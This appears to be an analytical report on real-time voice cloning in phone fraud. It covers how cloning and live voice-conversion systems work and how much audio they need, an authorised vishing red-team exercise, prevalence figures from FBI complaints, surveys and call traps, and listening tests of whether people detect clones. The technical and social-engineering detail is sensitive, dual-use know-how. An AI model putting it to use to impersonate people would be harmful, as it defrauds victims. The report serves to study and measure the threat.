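# Real-time voice cloning in phone fraud: how much it raises success, and who bears the losses

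## What is real-time voice cloning, and how is it used in a fraud call?

Real-time voice cloning is the use of software to speak in a specific person's voice during a live conversation. The software produces new speech, called a voice clone, from a recording of that person, which a fraudster can often find in online videos. The fraudster can then pose as someone the victim knows and trusts on a phone call.

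Such calls are a form of social engineering, which means obtaining money, information or access by deceiving people rather than by breaking into systems. Social engineering by phone call or voice message is called voice phishing, or vishing. In impersonation fraud, the caller poses as a relative, an employer, a bank, a company or an official.

The distress scam, often called the grandparent scam, does not require AI. For example, a young man in tears phones an elderly woman, calls her Grandma, says he has crashed the car and is in jail, and begs her to send money without telling his parents. The line is poor and she has a grandson of about that age, so she assumes it is him. In March 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, described much the same plot and warned that scammers could now carry it out with a cloned voice. One reader replied that their in-laws had received such a call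 about five years earlier, when cloning a voice still took real skill. Several others wrote that the caller had sounded just like their grandchild, but none mentioned a recording, so nobody can tell which of those voices were cloned.

Fraudsters can also run the scam by text message, without a voice. According to *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by the antivirus company McAfee, UK victims reported losing £1.5 million over four months to a WhatsApp version, and Australian victims of the "Hi Mom" version lost an average of $5,742 each in 2022.

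Phone scams already work without voice AI, so the useful question is how much voice AI adds. The compliance rate is the share of people called who do, or say they would do, what the caller asks. Uplift is the change in that rate from adding one feature, such as a cloned voice, to an otherwise identical call.

### Four kinds of voice AI

People use "voice cloning" loosely for four things: a pre-recorded clip in a cloned voice, a human fraudster using software that converts their voice as they talk, an AI caller with a generic voice, and an AI caller with a cloned voice. They differ in who chooses the words and in whether the victim could recognise the voice.

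To make a pre-recorded clip, the fraudster types a sentence and software reads it out in the voice of the person being impersonated. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described one influential way of doing this. Its system, VALL-E, turns a short recording into numerical codes that capture both the words and the sound of the voice. A model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech then predicts how the codes would continue if the same speaker read the new sentence, and a decoder turns the result into sound. Delay hardly matters because the fraudster prepares the clip in advance.

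*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, by Alobera, López and Lasa for the security firm NCC Group, finds two ways of answering a victim's questions in a cloned voice unsatisfactory, because recorded sentences cannot follow a conversation and typing each reply for software to speak leaves an unnatural gap. A recorded clip is better suited to a voicemail. One reader of the FTC's warning described a message in the voice of a friend who was supposedly under arrest in Mexico and needed a lawyer. The voice seemed authentic, but the message used phrases that the friend never used, and she was back at work.

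Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. Producing an utterance takes more than 600 milliseconds, so people must prepare their answers while the other person is still talking. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians* found that speakers tolerated or ignored line delays of up to about 200 milliseconds. Delays of about 500 milliseconds or more led to silences and to people talking over each other, though in 122 of 151 such episodes one person stopped after a syllable or two and the conversation went on.

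McAfee advises potential victims to ask an unexpected question, partly because the fraudster may have to generate a new reply and the pause may arouse suspicion. But a pause may not make the victim suspicious. In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) added delays of up to 1.2 seconds to calls. People rated the connection no differently, but they found the other person less attentive and less conscientious. A grandmother might well attribute a late answer to shock. However, people who know each other's normal reaction speed more readily notice a problem with the line, and callers in 2014 had little reason to suspect software.

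Real-time voice conversion avoids most of the problem by keeping a human on the call. The fraudster talks into a microphone and the software changes only the voice. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one component processes incoming speech in 20-millisecond slices. It extracts the sounds being pronounced, their rhythm and their melody, and discards as much as possible of the speaker's own voice. Another component condenses a short recording of the person being imitated into a fixed description of their voice. A decoder combines the two outputs.

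Li and colleagues compared four such systems and found built-in delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, not counting computing time. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total delay of 77 milliseconds for its system, and *MeanVC* (2025) reports 212 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for enough speech to process. The phone network adds its own delay, but the delay from conversion alone is close to what the patients and clinicians tolerated. The fraudster can answer any question as fast as they can think of a reply. The voice sounds like the target's, but the manner of speaking is largely the fraudster's.

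An AI caller has no human operator. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Sounds Vishy*, built one from commercial services to study the threat. Software transcribes what the person on the line says, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The cycle repeats until somebody ends the call. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on AI phone agents in health care, calculates the wait before each reply by adding the time taken to detect that the person has finished, complete the transcript, get the first words from the language model, get the first sound from the synthesiser, and play it. When the wait is regularly longer than is normal in conversation, people interrupt more or lose interest. Figueiredo and colleagues shortened it by sending the reply to the synthesiser in pieces, so that the caller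 starts speaking before the whole reply is written.

The AI caller used ready-made voices, so it needed no recording of anyone. A generic voice doesn't hinder a caller who poses as a bank or a delivery company, since the victim has never heard the clerk's voice, but it seriously hinders one who poses as the victim's grandson.

An AI caller with a cloned voice runs through the same cycle, but the last step uses the clone instead of a ready-made voice. This need not slow the caller down. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech system, reports that cloned speech begins 83 to 114 milliseconds after the request. The system accepts voice recordings of 3 to 30 seconds, and its developers recommend 20 to 30. The language model has only the facts about the family that the fraudster gave it, so it has to improvise if the target brings up any other memory.

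### The "three seconds" claim

The best-known figure for how much audio a voice clone requires is three seconds, which comes from two publications in the first half of 2023. In January, Wang and colleagues gave VALL-E three-second recordings of speakers who were not in its training data. Six listeners rated how closely the results resembled the speaker on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the clones 4.38 and genuine recordings 4.5. On another set of recordings, with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 against 4.29, and automatic measures of likeness rose when the researchers lengthened the sample to five and then ten seconds. VALL-E was reading typed text aloud, and nobody held a conversation with it.

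McAfee popularized the 85% figure for voice cloning in May. Its researchers ran three to four seconds of a colleague's voice through a free tool and judged the result an "estimated 85%" match on their own scale of likeness, where 85% or more counted as high. The report describes no test on outside listeners or on the colleague's family. The company's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, said simply that three seconds are enough to clone a voice. By 2026, Entrepreneur was telling its readers that criminals can do it with "85% accuracy", although the figure is not a measured success rate.

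Later measurements suggest that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a recognisable voice, and that more audio often improves the likeness. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cloned 30 speakers from samples of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds and compared each clone with a separate genuine recording of the same person. The likeness score, which cannot exceed 1, rose from 0.378 to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. One part of the system always used the full 24 seconds, which helped the 3-second clones. On a similar measure used by Wang and colleagues, pairs of genuine recordings by the same speaker scored 0.754.

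Other systems gain much less from extra audio. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), likeness to the speaker levels off with a 4-second sample. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), the likeness rating rises only from 3.87 with 2 seconds of audio to 4.03 with 8 seconds. Recording quality may matter more than these differences in length. *Alania-2* skipped 29 to 49% of the words when background noise in the sample was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, so a clip filmed at a party could cause similar problems.

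A few seconds of audio also miss much of how a person talks. A deepfake researcher wrote in Fortune (2025) that a few seconds now produce a convincing clone with natural intonation, rhythm and emphasis, but intonation can sound natural without matching that person's. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave one system between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of each speaker's audio. The sound of the voice barely changed with longer recordings. Speaking rate, emphasis and melody, the habits a close relative knows best, generally moved closer to the real person's as the recordings lengthened to about ten minutes.

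### NCC Group's live demonstration

The best-documented use of live conversion against real organisations comes from NCC Group, which published it on 30 September 2025. In *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, Lasa, Alobera and López (2025) report needing "as little as five minutes" of audio, far more than three seconds. They needed more because they further trained an existing voice model on recordings of the one person they wanted to imitate, instead of giving a finished system a short sample.

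They collected those recordings from public sources, as a criminal would, and removed noise and other people's voices. Training took a few hours on a laptop. A consultant then spoke normally into a microphone, and the software converted the speech into the imitated person's voice for a phone call that displayed that person's number. The imitated person had consented. Faking the displayed number is an old technique that doesn't involve AI.

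NCC Group's clients hire it to attack them with real-time voice cloning and find their weaknesses. In these authorised attacks, a voice phishing specialist studied the target's speech patterns and the client's internal procedures, prepared a script, and then made the calls. Alobera and colleagues report that the calls obtained confidential information and persuaded staff in key operational roles to reset passwords and change email addresses. They conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect victims to notice the deception.

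NCC Group's demonstration shows that the method works on real employees at least some of the time, but not how often, because the consultants published neither the number of calls nor a success rate. They also had no comparison calls in which the same specialist used the same script and faked number but spoke in an unfamiliar voice. A skilled caller with inside knowledge and a trusted number on the screen may well get a password reset without a cloned voice, so the clone could have added a lot to the success rate or almost nothing. NCC Group also sells these exercises. TechNewsWorld's article on the work, *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, quotes an outside consultant who said that live cloning "dramatically increases the success rate" but gave no figures either.

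### The stages of a fraud call

A fraudster makes money only if a call gets through six stages, and the losses are the product of what happens at each:

money lost = calls placed × share answered × share continued × share believed × share complied with × share that ends in a loss × average loss

Each share is a share of the calls that reached the previous stage. As an invented example, suppose a gang places 10,000 calls, 3,000 people answer, 900 stay on the line past the opening, 90 believe the story, 45 agree to pay and 30 lose money. The number who lose money would double to 60 if a cloned voice doubled the number who believe the story, or if an AI caller let the gang place twice as many calls, as long as the other shares stayed the same. The victims' losses would look the same in both cases, but the remedies might be quite different.

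| Stage | What has to happen | Where voice AI could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | Somebody or something dials | Both kinds of AI caller, which need no operator for each call |
| Answered | The person picks up | Hardly at all, although a cloned clip can go to voicemail |
| Continued | The person stays on the line | Live conversion and both kinds of AI caller, which can reply; long delays count against the AI callers |
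| Believed | The person accepts who is calling | A cloned clip, live conversion and an AI caller in a cloned voice, if the victim knows the real voice; a generic voice can pass for a stranger's |
| Complied with | The person does what the caller asks | Live conversion and both kinds of AI caller, which can respond to doubts |
| Money lost | The payment goes through and stays gone | Not directly; the means of payment matters more |

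An AI caller in a cloned voice could in theory raise both the number of calls and the share believed, but the fraudster then needs a recording of the right relative for every family, which limits how many calls are worth placing. McAfee's report suggests that a near-perfect match may be unnecessary because a frightened listener takes a mental shortcut, but McAfee did not test this.

Experiments usually cover only some of the stages. Figueiredo and colleagues tested their AI caller on 240 volunteers who role-played employees of a fictitious company, so their results are evidence of whether people continue, believe and comply, but hardly of whether a stranger would pick up. NCC Group's calls ended with information and password resets, not stolen money. Even if the calls are word for word the same, the compliance rate will be higher among people who have agreed to take part than among all the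 numbers a gang dials.

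## How often do fraudsters use a cloned voice?

No agency appears to count how many fraud calls use a cloned voice. The nearest official figure comes from the US Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects complaints about fraud and other crime that relies on digital technology. In the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the center tagged AI-related complaints for the first time. It counted 22,364 of them (2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.877 billion total).

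### The FBI's AI tag

Most AI-related fraud losses have little to do with phone calls from a familiar voice. The table lists the larger types of crime and a few smaller ones in which the criminal often poses as someone else. In business email compromise, someone posing as an executive or supplier tricks an organisation into paying.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this crime type |
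|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
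| All AI-related complaints, including types not shown | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these schemes to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and to fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Victims may well hear a cloned voice in a fake endorsement on social media or in a video call, rather than from a caller posing as their grandson.

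The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses from distress scams, but doesn't make clear whether that covers all of them or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. The sum is about 0.6% of AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses reported to the center.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Most of the gap arises because investment complaints, which involve very large sums, make up about a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without them, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

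The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That can overcount cloned voices, because a fake profile picture or an email written by a chatbot would qualify. Read literally, the criterion also covers a complaint about a bogus investment platform that advertised "AI trading". A complaint also qualifies if the victim only suspects that a voice was cloned.

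The tag can also undercount them. Someone who never doubted the voice has no reason to mention AI, and someone too ashamed to complain does not appear. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys* (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, 2025) recounts that Alphonse de Candolle raised a similar problem in 1830, when he pointed out that factors other than the crimes themselves probably shaped France's first national court statistics.

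SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible for AI in crime as a whole, since chatbots leave few traces that a victim would notice. It isn't true of cloned voices, because much of the total has nothing to do with them.

If every AI-related complaint about business email compromise, tech support fraud, confidence and romance fraud, and government impersonation had involved a cloned voice on the phone, there would be 1,595 such complaints and $76 million in losses, or 0.4% of all reported losses. That assumption is generous, but the totals exclude victims who never mentioned AI and the 8,868 AI-related complaints missing from the FBI's breakdown by crime type.

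### What people tell surveys

Consumers report cloned calls far more often. In Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026), one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past 12 months. Hiya describes this as a call in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognises. The company surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries, in December 2025 and January 2026 according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread*. Across the six countries, 31% said they had received such a call and another 15% did not know, according to Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse, both in volume and in targeting*.

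In Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), 29.7% of 1,614 US adults reported a deepfake call. Truecaller's description also includes celebrities and public figures, so an advertisement in a film star's voice could count. McAfee's 2023 survey produced another "one in four" by combining the 10% who said that a scammer had targeted them with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew.

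All three companies sell protection. Hiya sells spam filtering and voice detection to phone operators, and warns them in its press release that 38% of subscribers are likely to switch provider if they feel unprotected from AI scams. Truecaller makes a call-protection app, and McAfee sells security software. Their figures may still be right, but companies that sell protection have little reason to ask respondents how they knew the voice was fake.

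The survey results also conflict. Hiya found that one in 12 Americans had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, while Truecaller's figure was one in four. Truecaller counted text messages as well as calls, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

Reported losses are easier to check than the number of calls, and the losses in one UK survey cannot be right. *Deepfake phone calls*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, repeats the results of a January 2025 survey by Hiya. A quarter of UK consumers said they had received a deepfake call. Two in five of those had fallen for the scam, and a third had lost money, with an average loss of £13,342. Even if the third refers only to those who fell for it, about 3.3% of UK adults would have lost an average of £13,342 each. That comes to £445 for every adult in the country, or roughly £24 billion a year, which is more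 than the FBI recorded in 2025 for all cybercrime in the United States, a country with about five times as many people.

Figures like these lose their caveats when others repeat them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026) has an AI-generated summary in which deepfake calls "have targeted one in four Americans". The survey shows only that one in four said they had been targeted, although the headline of Hiya's own press release also stated it as fact. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, an August 2026 article on German shock calls, traces a similar case. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance surveyed 2,000 consumers and estimated losses of €10.6 billion from fraud of every kind. The figure was later attributed to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and Europol as an estimate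 of AI fraud, though neither had made one.

### Why surveys of rare events run high

Florêncio and Herley (2016) explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why the errors in such surveys are mostly overestimates. When a crime is rare, far more people in the sample can wrongly say yes than can wrongly say no, because nearly everyone is a non-victim. If a crime affects 1% of the population and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported victims may be invented. A larger sample doesn't help, because the share of false answers stays the same.

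Suppose, for illustration, that last year 2% of people received a scam call that used a cloned voice and all of them know it, and that 5% of everyone else wrongly think they did.

share who say yes = 2% + (98% × 5%) = 6.9%

The survey result is more than three times the true rate, and 71% of the people who answer yes are mistaken. If half of the people who did receive a cloned-voice call never noticed the clone, the result falls only to 5.9%. Victims who are fooled can therefore lower the figure by at most two percentage points, which is far less than mistaken respondents can raise it.

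By the same arithmetic, Hiya's 25% could reflect a true rate anywhere from zero to 25%, depending on how many people who received no cloned call wrongly think they did. If 5% of them are mistaken, the true rate is 21%. If 20% are, it is about 6%, and if 25% are, it is zero. Nobody has measured that error rate, but 20% is plausible. Hiya reports that Americans each get nearly ten unwanted calls a week, or about 500 a year, and that 86% of unidentified calls go unanswered, which leaves about 70 answered calls. Someone who mistook one in 300 of those for a deepfake would have about a 20% chance of making the mistake at least once in the year.

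People sometimes mistake genuine voices for fakes. In a 2026 listening test by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, participants recognised genuine recordings as genuine only 64.1% of the time, according to Notebookcheck. They were listening for fakes, so the error rate on ordinary calls is probably lower.

Who answers the survey also matters. Florêncio and Herley show that the estimated rate of a rare crime is roughly the true rate times the ratio of victims' response rate to non-victims'. If victims are five times as likely to take part, the estimate is about five times the true rate. They think something like this happened to a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, which put the rate of phishing victims at about ten times the estimates from other methods. People who have recently had a frightening call may well be more willing to answer questions about phone scams.

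The problem is worse for losses, because a reported loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people adds $10 billion to a national estimate for 200 million. If Hiya interviewed about 2,000 people in Britain, its average loss of £13,342 came from perhaps 70 of them, and one false claim of £500,000 would have raised that average by about £7,000.

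The same kind of error can create a false link between cloned voices and losses. According to Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report*, 53% of respondents who had lost money to a scam reported a deepfake call, compared with 22% of those who were targeted but lost no money. Deepfakes may be more effective, but people who have lost money also have a motive to conclude that the voice was a perfect fake, and respondents who invent answers may say yes to both questions.

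This argument assumes that cloned calls are rare, which is the point in dispute. If half the population had received one, as many people could wrongly say no as wrongly say yes, and the bias would largely disappear. So the argument cannot show that 25% is wrong, only that a survey alone cannot distinguish 2% from 20%. Settling the question requires evidence other than surveys.

### Phone lines that collect unwanted calls

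A call trap, or honeypot, is a set of phone numbers that exist only to receive unwanted calls. Researchers can examine the audio, so they don't have to rely on people's memories, which may be mistaken. Hiya runs more than 100,000 such numbers. Between 10 January and 20 March 2025, its staff ran calls to its US numbers through its own detection software. The software detected AI-generated audio in 25% of the 8,455 calls with enough speech to analyse. The staff then examined a subset of the calls with AI audio and classed 55% as fraud and 35% as legal but annoying. If the subset was typical, about 14% of the analysed calls were fraudulent and used AI audio.

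That is evidence that fraudsters were already using synthetic speech on a large scale in early 2025, but it is little evidence about clones, because AI audio includes generic voices reading out messages about loans. A call trap is also unlikely to catch distress scams, since a fraudster with a copy of someone's voice will call that person's family, not a trap number. In its account of the trap, Hiya links to news stories for its examples of voice-clone scams.

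The 25% also depends on the detector's accuracy. Hiya gives no error rate alongside the result, and wrongly flagging even a few calls in a hundred would inflate the share. Hiya also does not publish what share of calls without AI audio were fraudulent, so there is no published comparison to support its statement that AI calls are "significantly more likely to be fraudulent".

Nobody outside the companies that sell detectors seems to have published a measurement of synthetic speech in recorded scam calls. The largest recent call trap with published methods comes from the communications company Infobip. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, logged 9.7 million calls to more than 100,000 numbers around the world between June 2025 and February 2026, with two breaks. They transcribed the recorded calls and analysed about 24,000 that were at least a quarter speech. Among the American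 calls, the largest groups offered benefits, grants or help with a business's listing on Google. Elsewhere, loans and debt were the most common subjects. The researchers sorted the calls into seven categories, none of which was a relative in distress.

Altwlkany and colleagues did not test whether the voices were synthetic. For legal reasons, their trap answered with a message saying that the number was out of service and that a recording would start in five seconds. This would have driven away most human fraudsters, with or without voice conversion. When they switched from rejecting calls to answering them, the number of calls sometimes fell tenfold. Their results therefore describe bulk automated calls, which would use a generic AI voice rather than a clone of a relative's voice. They have published 677 of the recordings, a small sample that other researchers could now run through detection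 software.

### What police and security agencies can establish

To prove that a fraudster used a clone, investigators need a recording they can test, the fraudster's software or a confession. Most victims have only their memory of a voice. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, October 2026) reported that, according to police, scammers had used AI to copy a sheriff's voice and impersonate him. Officials whose voices are public are easy targets for cloning. The sheriff can confirm that he did not make the call, but that would not rule out a human mimic, and the police statement is not a court finding.

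It is harder to judge whether distress scams use cloned voices. In one common version, which police in German-speaking countries call a shock call, a caller posing as a police officer says that the victim's son or daughter has caused a serious accident, then briefly puts a sobbing "child" on the line. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Week 31* (2026), published on 4 August, that many people who receive these calls are convinced they heard their own child. The NCSC considers a cloned voice conceivable, but thinks it equally possible that people under stress believe they recognise a voice. It cannot tell which happened in individual cases.

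Even people who work for the police can mistake a caller's voice for a relative's. Polizei NRW's *Cashing in by phone call* quotes an assistant at the state criminal police office in Düsseldorf. A crying young woman phoned her at half past three in the morning about a car accident. "I was sure it was my daughter," the assistant says. After a few minutes another woman took over, posing as a court employee. A few words between sobs reveal little of a person's normal voice, so a stranger might fool a parent this way without any software.

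Notebookcheck describes a similar call from July 2026. A caller posing as a doctor told an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, Germany, that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and needed €30,000 in bail. A woman posing as the victim's daughter then came on the line. According to the police, her voice was so similar to the real daughter's that the victim initially believed her. Nobody checked whether the voice was a clone. The victim fetched the money, but on the way to hand it over she met her grandson, who called the police.

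German police recorded 4,798 grandparent scams and shock calls in 2025, down from 6,658 the year before, although losses rose to €49 million. Their statistics don't record whether AI was involved. The Austrian Interior Ministry counted about 700 shock calls and €10 million in losses in 2025, and believes the true number is higher because many victims are too ashamed to report the calls. Its count also combines calls by human actors with calls that used cloned voices.

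Some cases look like the work of human actors, but the evidence for that is just as thin. On 29 April 2026, Bavarian police reported that fraudsters had taken money from three Russian-speaking pensioners in Regensburg and Amberg in a single afternoon. Notebookcheck's author argues that a caller who negotiates freely in Russian and responds flexibly to an 89-year-old's questions must be human. But a language model can now improvise in Russian too, and a fraudster who uses live voice conversion is a human on the phone, so a responsive conversation doesn't rule out a cloned voice.

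The NCSC also receives only a few reports of attempted scams that appear to use AI-generated interactive voices or video, which it calls "still isolated cases". It knows of no case in which scammers cloned a voice from a brief "hello" on a silent call, a common fear. It has heard of scammers who phoned people to record their voices, mainly in attacks on companies. The NCSC considers this method too slow for mass fraud because scammers must keep the person talking long enough to collect the audio.

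### Prevalence in late 2026

Fraudsters very probably use cloned voices on the phone, but scams that clone a relative's voice account for a very small share of the money Americans report losing to cybercrime. Even if victims of distress scams reported only a tenth of their losses while all other victims reported everything, the $5 million in reported losses would grow to $50 million, about a quarter of one percent of the 2025 total. Business losses are a separate calculation, and the FBI's $30 million for AI-related business email compromise includes losses from emails written by chatbots.

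The share of people who receive such calls is much less certain. It could be well below 1% of American adults a year or several percent. Either rate would fit both Hiya's survey and the FBI's complaints, because most people who receive a scam call hang up and tell nobody. The claim that a quarter of adults had a call in the cloned voice of someone they know rests entirely on what respondents believed about calls that nobody examined. But Hiya's call trap suggests that generic synthetic speech was already common in bulk scam calls by early 2025.

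Most of these figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. The FBI's complaints cover 2025, and Hiya conducted its latest survey last winter. The NCSC's judgement is more recent, but it comes from one small country. The NCSC expects cloned voices to spread as cheaper models improve, once scammers can use them profitably. The FBI did not use the AI tag in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot yet show a trend. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) appeared on 7 April, so the first year-on-year comparison may come in spring 2027. That comparison will show whether more people mention AI in their complaints, but it won't show how many of them heard a cloned voice unless the FBI adds a tag for voice cloning.

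## Can people hear that a voice is cloned?

People usually can't tell that a voice is cloned if they have never heard the speaker before. In listening tests with good commercial clones, strangers do slightly to moderately better than guessing. It is much less certain whether a mother can tell that a clone of her son's voice is fake, because hardly anyone has tested it.

A clone can fail by sounding artificial or by sounding like somebody else.

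### Does the clone sound like the right person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only each speaker's first two recorded answers. In their identity test, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for all the pairs of real recordings by one speaker, 83% of the pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of the pairs of different people with similar voices.

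Clones did worse in a larger test. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used another commercial system to clone the voices of 100 American public figures and collected judgments from 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same person and 26% for recordings of two different people. In 78% of all judgments, the listener could not name the speaker.

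The two tests' results differ less than they seem to. Tang and Groh took their recordings from interviews and podcasts, and a stranger's voice can vary a good deal from one interview to the next. Barrington's speakers recorded all their answers through the same web application, which probably made the recordings easier to match. The fair comparison is between a clone and a second real recording of the same speaker. The clones did worse by 10 percentage points in Tang and Groh's test and by 17 in Barrington's.

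### Does it sound human?

In the naturalness test, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 other people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were worse at spotting clones made from about four minutes of speech. Fifty UK residents heard one sentence from each of 40 real people and 40 clones. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. Another 50 people heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. They judged 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones to be human.

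Each of these percentages is misleading on its own because it reflects both how well listeners can tell the voices apart and how readily they say "fake". Someone who calls every voice fake catches every clone but also rejects every genuine caller. Lavan's two experiments used the same 40 real recordings, yet listeners accepted 81% of them as real in one and 62% in the other, presumably because convincing clones made them more suspicious of every voice.

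Signal detection theory measures a listener's ability to tell real voices from clones separately from their general tendency to say "human" or "fake". It assumes that each clip gives the listener some impression of how human it sounds. Impressions from real voices form one bell curve and those from clones form another, and the listener says "human" when an impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime, measures the ability as the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, measures the tendency.

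d-prime = z(share of real voices judged human) − z(share of clones judged human)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For Lavan's clones:

d-prime = z(62%) − z(58%) = 0.305 − 0.202 = 0.10

An unbiased listener with a d-prime of 0.1 is right 52% of the time, compared with 69% for a d-prime of 1 and 84% for a d-prime of 2. The criterion is minus the average of the two z-values, or about −0.25. A negative value means that listeners tended to answer "human", so their 62% accuracy on real voices reflects that tendency much more than any ability to tell real voices from cloned ones.

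Lavan and colleagues also calculated d-prime for each listener and averaged the results. The average for clones was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.13 when they repeated the test with all three kinds of voice together. For generic voices they reported 1.30 in the original test and 2.93 in the repeat. The 2.93 is probably a mistake, because listeners in the repeat judged 72% of real voices and 39% of generic ones to be human, which gives a d-prime of only about 0.9.

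Barrington's percentages give a d-prime of about 0.7, so listeners were far from reliable but clearly better than guessing. One likely reason for the gap is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their clips, real and synthetic, and chose real recordings without stumbles, which took away cues that listeners might have used. Barrington's clips also included people talking freely, which listeners found easier to judge.

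*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to real fraud. The researchers wrote openings for four scam calls, about a bank, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two ready-made AI voices read them in calm and urgent tones, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure", and they were right 37.5% of the time.

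The researchers describe this result as reliably worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not the right benchmark. If listeners chose "unsure" a quarter of the time, they were right in exactly half of their other answers. That fits the reported d-prime, a measure of how well listeners told AI from human voices, which was about zero. With only 22 listeners and four voices, the result could also depend on the particular voices used. The scripts included "ums" and pauses, which listeners took as signs of a human. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human clips, perhaps because the human speakers were reading their "ums" from a script.

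### Are people getting worse at it?

Listeners did better against older systems. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. The fakes imitated one woman's voice in each language and were made with a method that was already dated. Listeners who judged one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real clips.

The 64.1% accuracy on genuine recordings that Notebookcheck reported comes from an online game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed 35,532 answers from 1,768 players, who heard fakes from 138 systems. They compared the results with a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that players are no worse at hearing flaws in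 synthetic speech but have grown more distrustful of real speech.

The figures suggest that players became both more suspicious and worse at telling fake voices from real ones. Their d-prime, which measures how well they tell the two apart, fell from 1.2 to 0.9. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes than before, about 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the game plays the hardest systems more often and some of the genuine recordings come from newer collections. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily buy.

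The table compares the tests. I calculated each d-prime from the average percentages, so it can differ slightly from the published averages across listeners.

| Test | Real clips judged real | Fake clips judged real | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 version of the online game, 13 older systems | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Mai and colleagues, older system | 68% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic commercial voices | 81% | 41% | 1.1 |
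| Lavan and colleagues, commercial clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues, commercial clones | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong, all 138 systems | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial services only | 64% | 39% | 0.6 |

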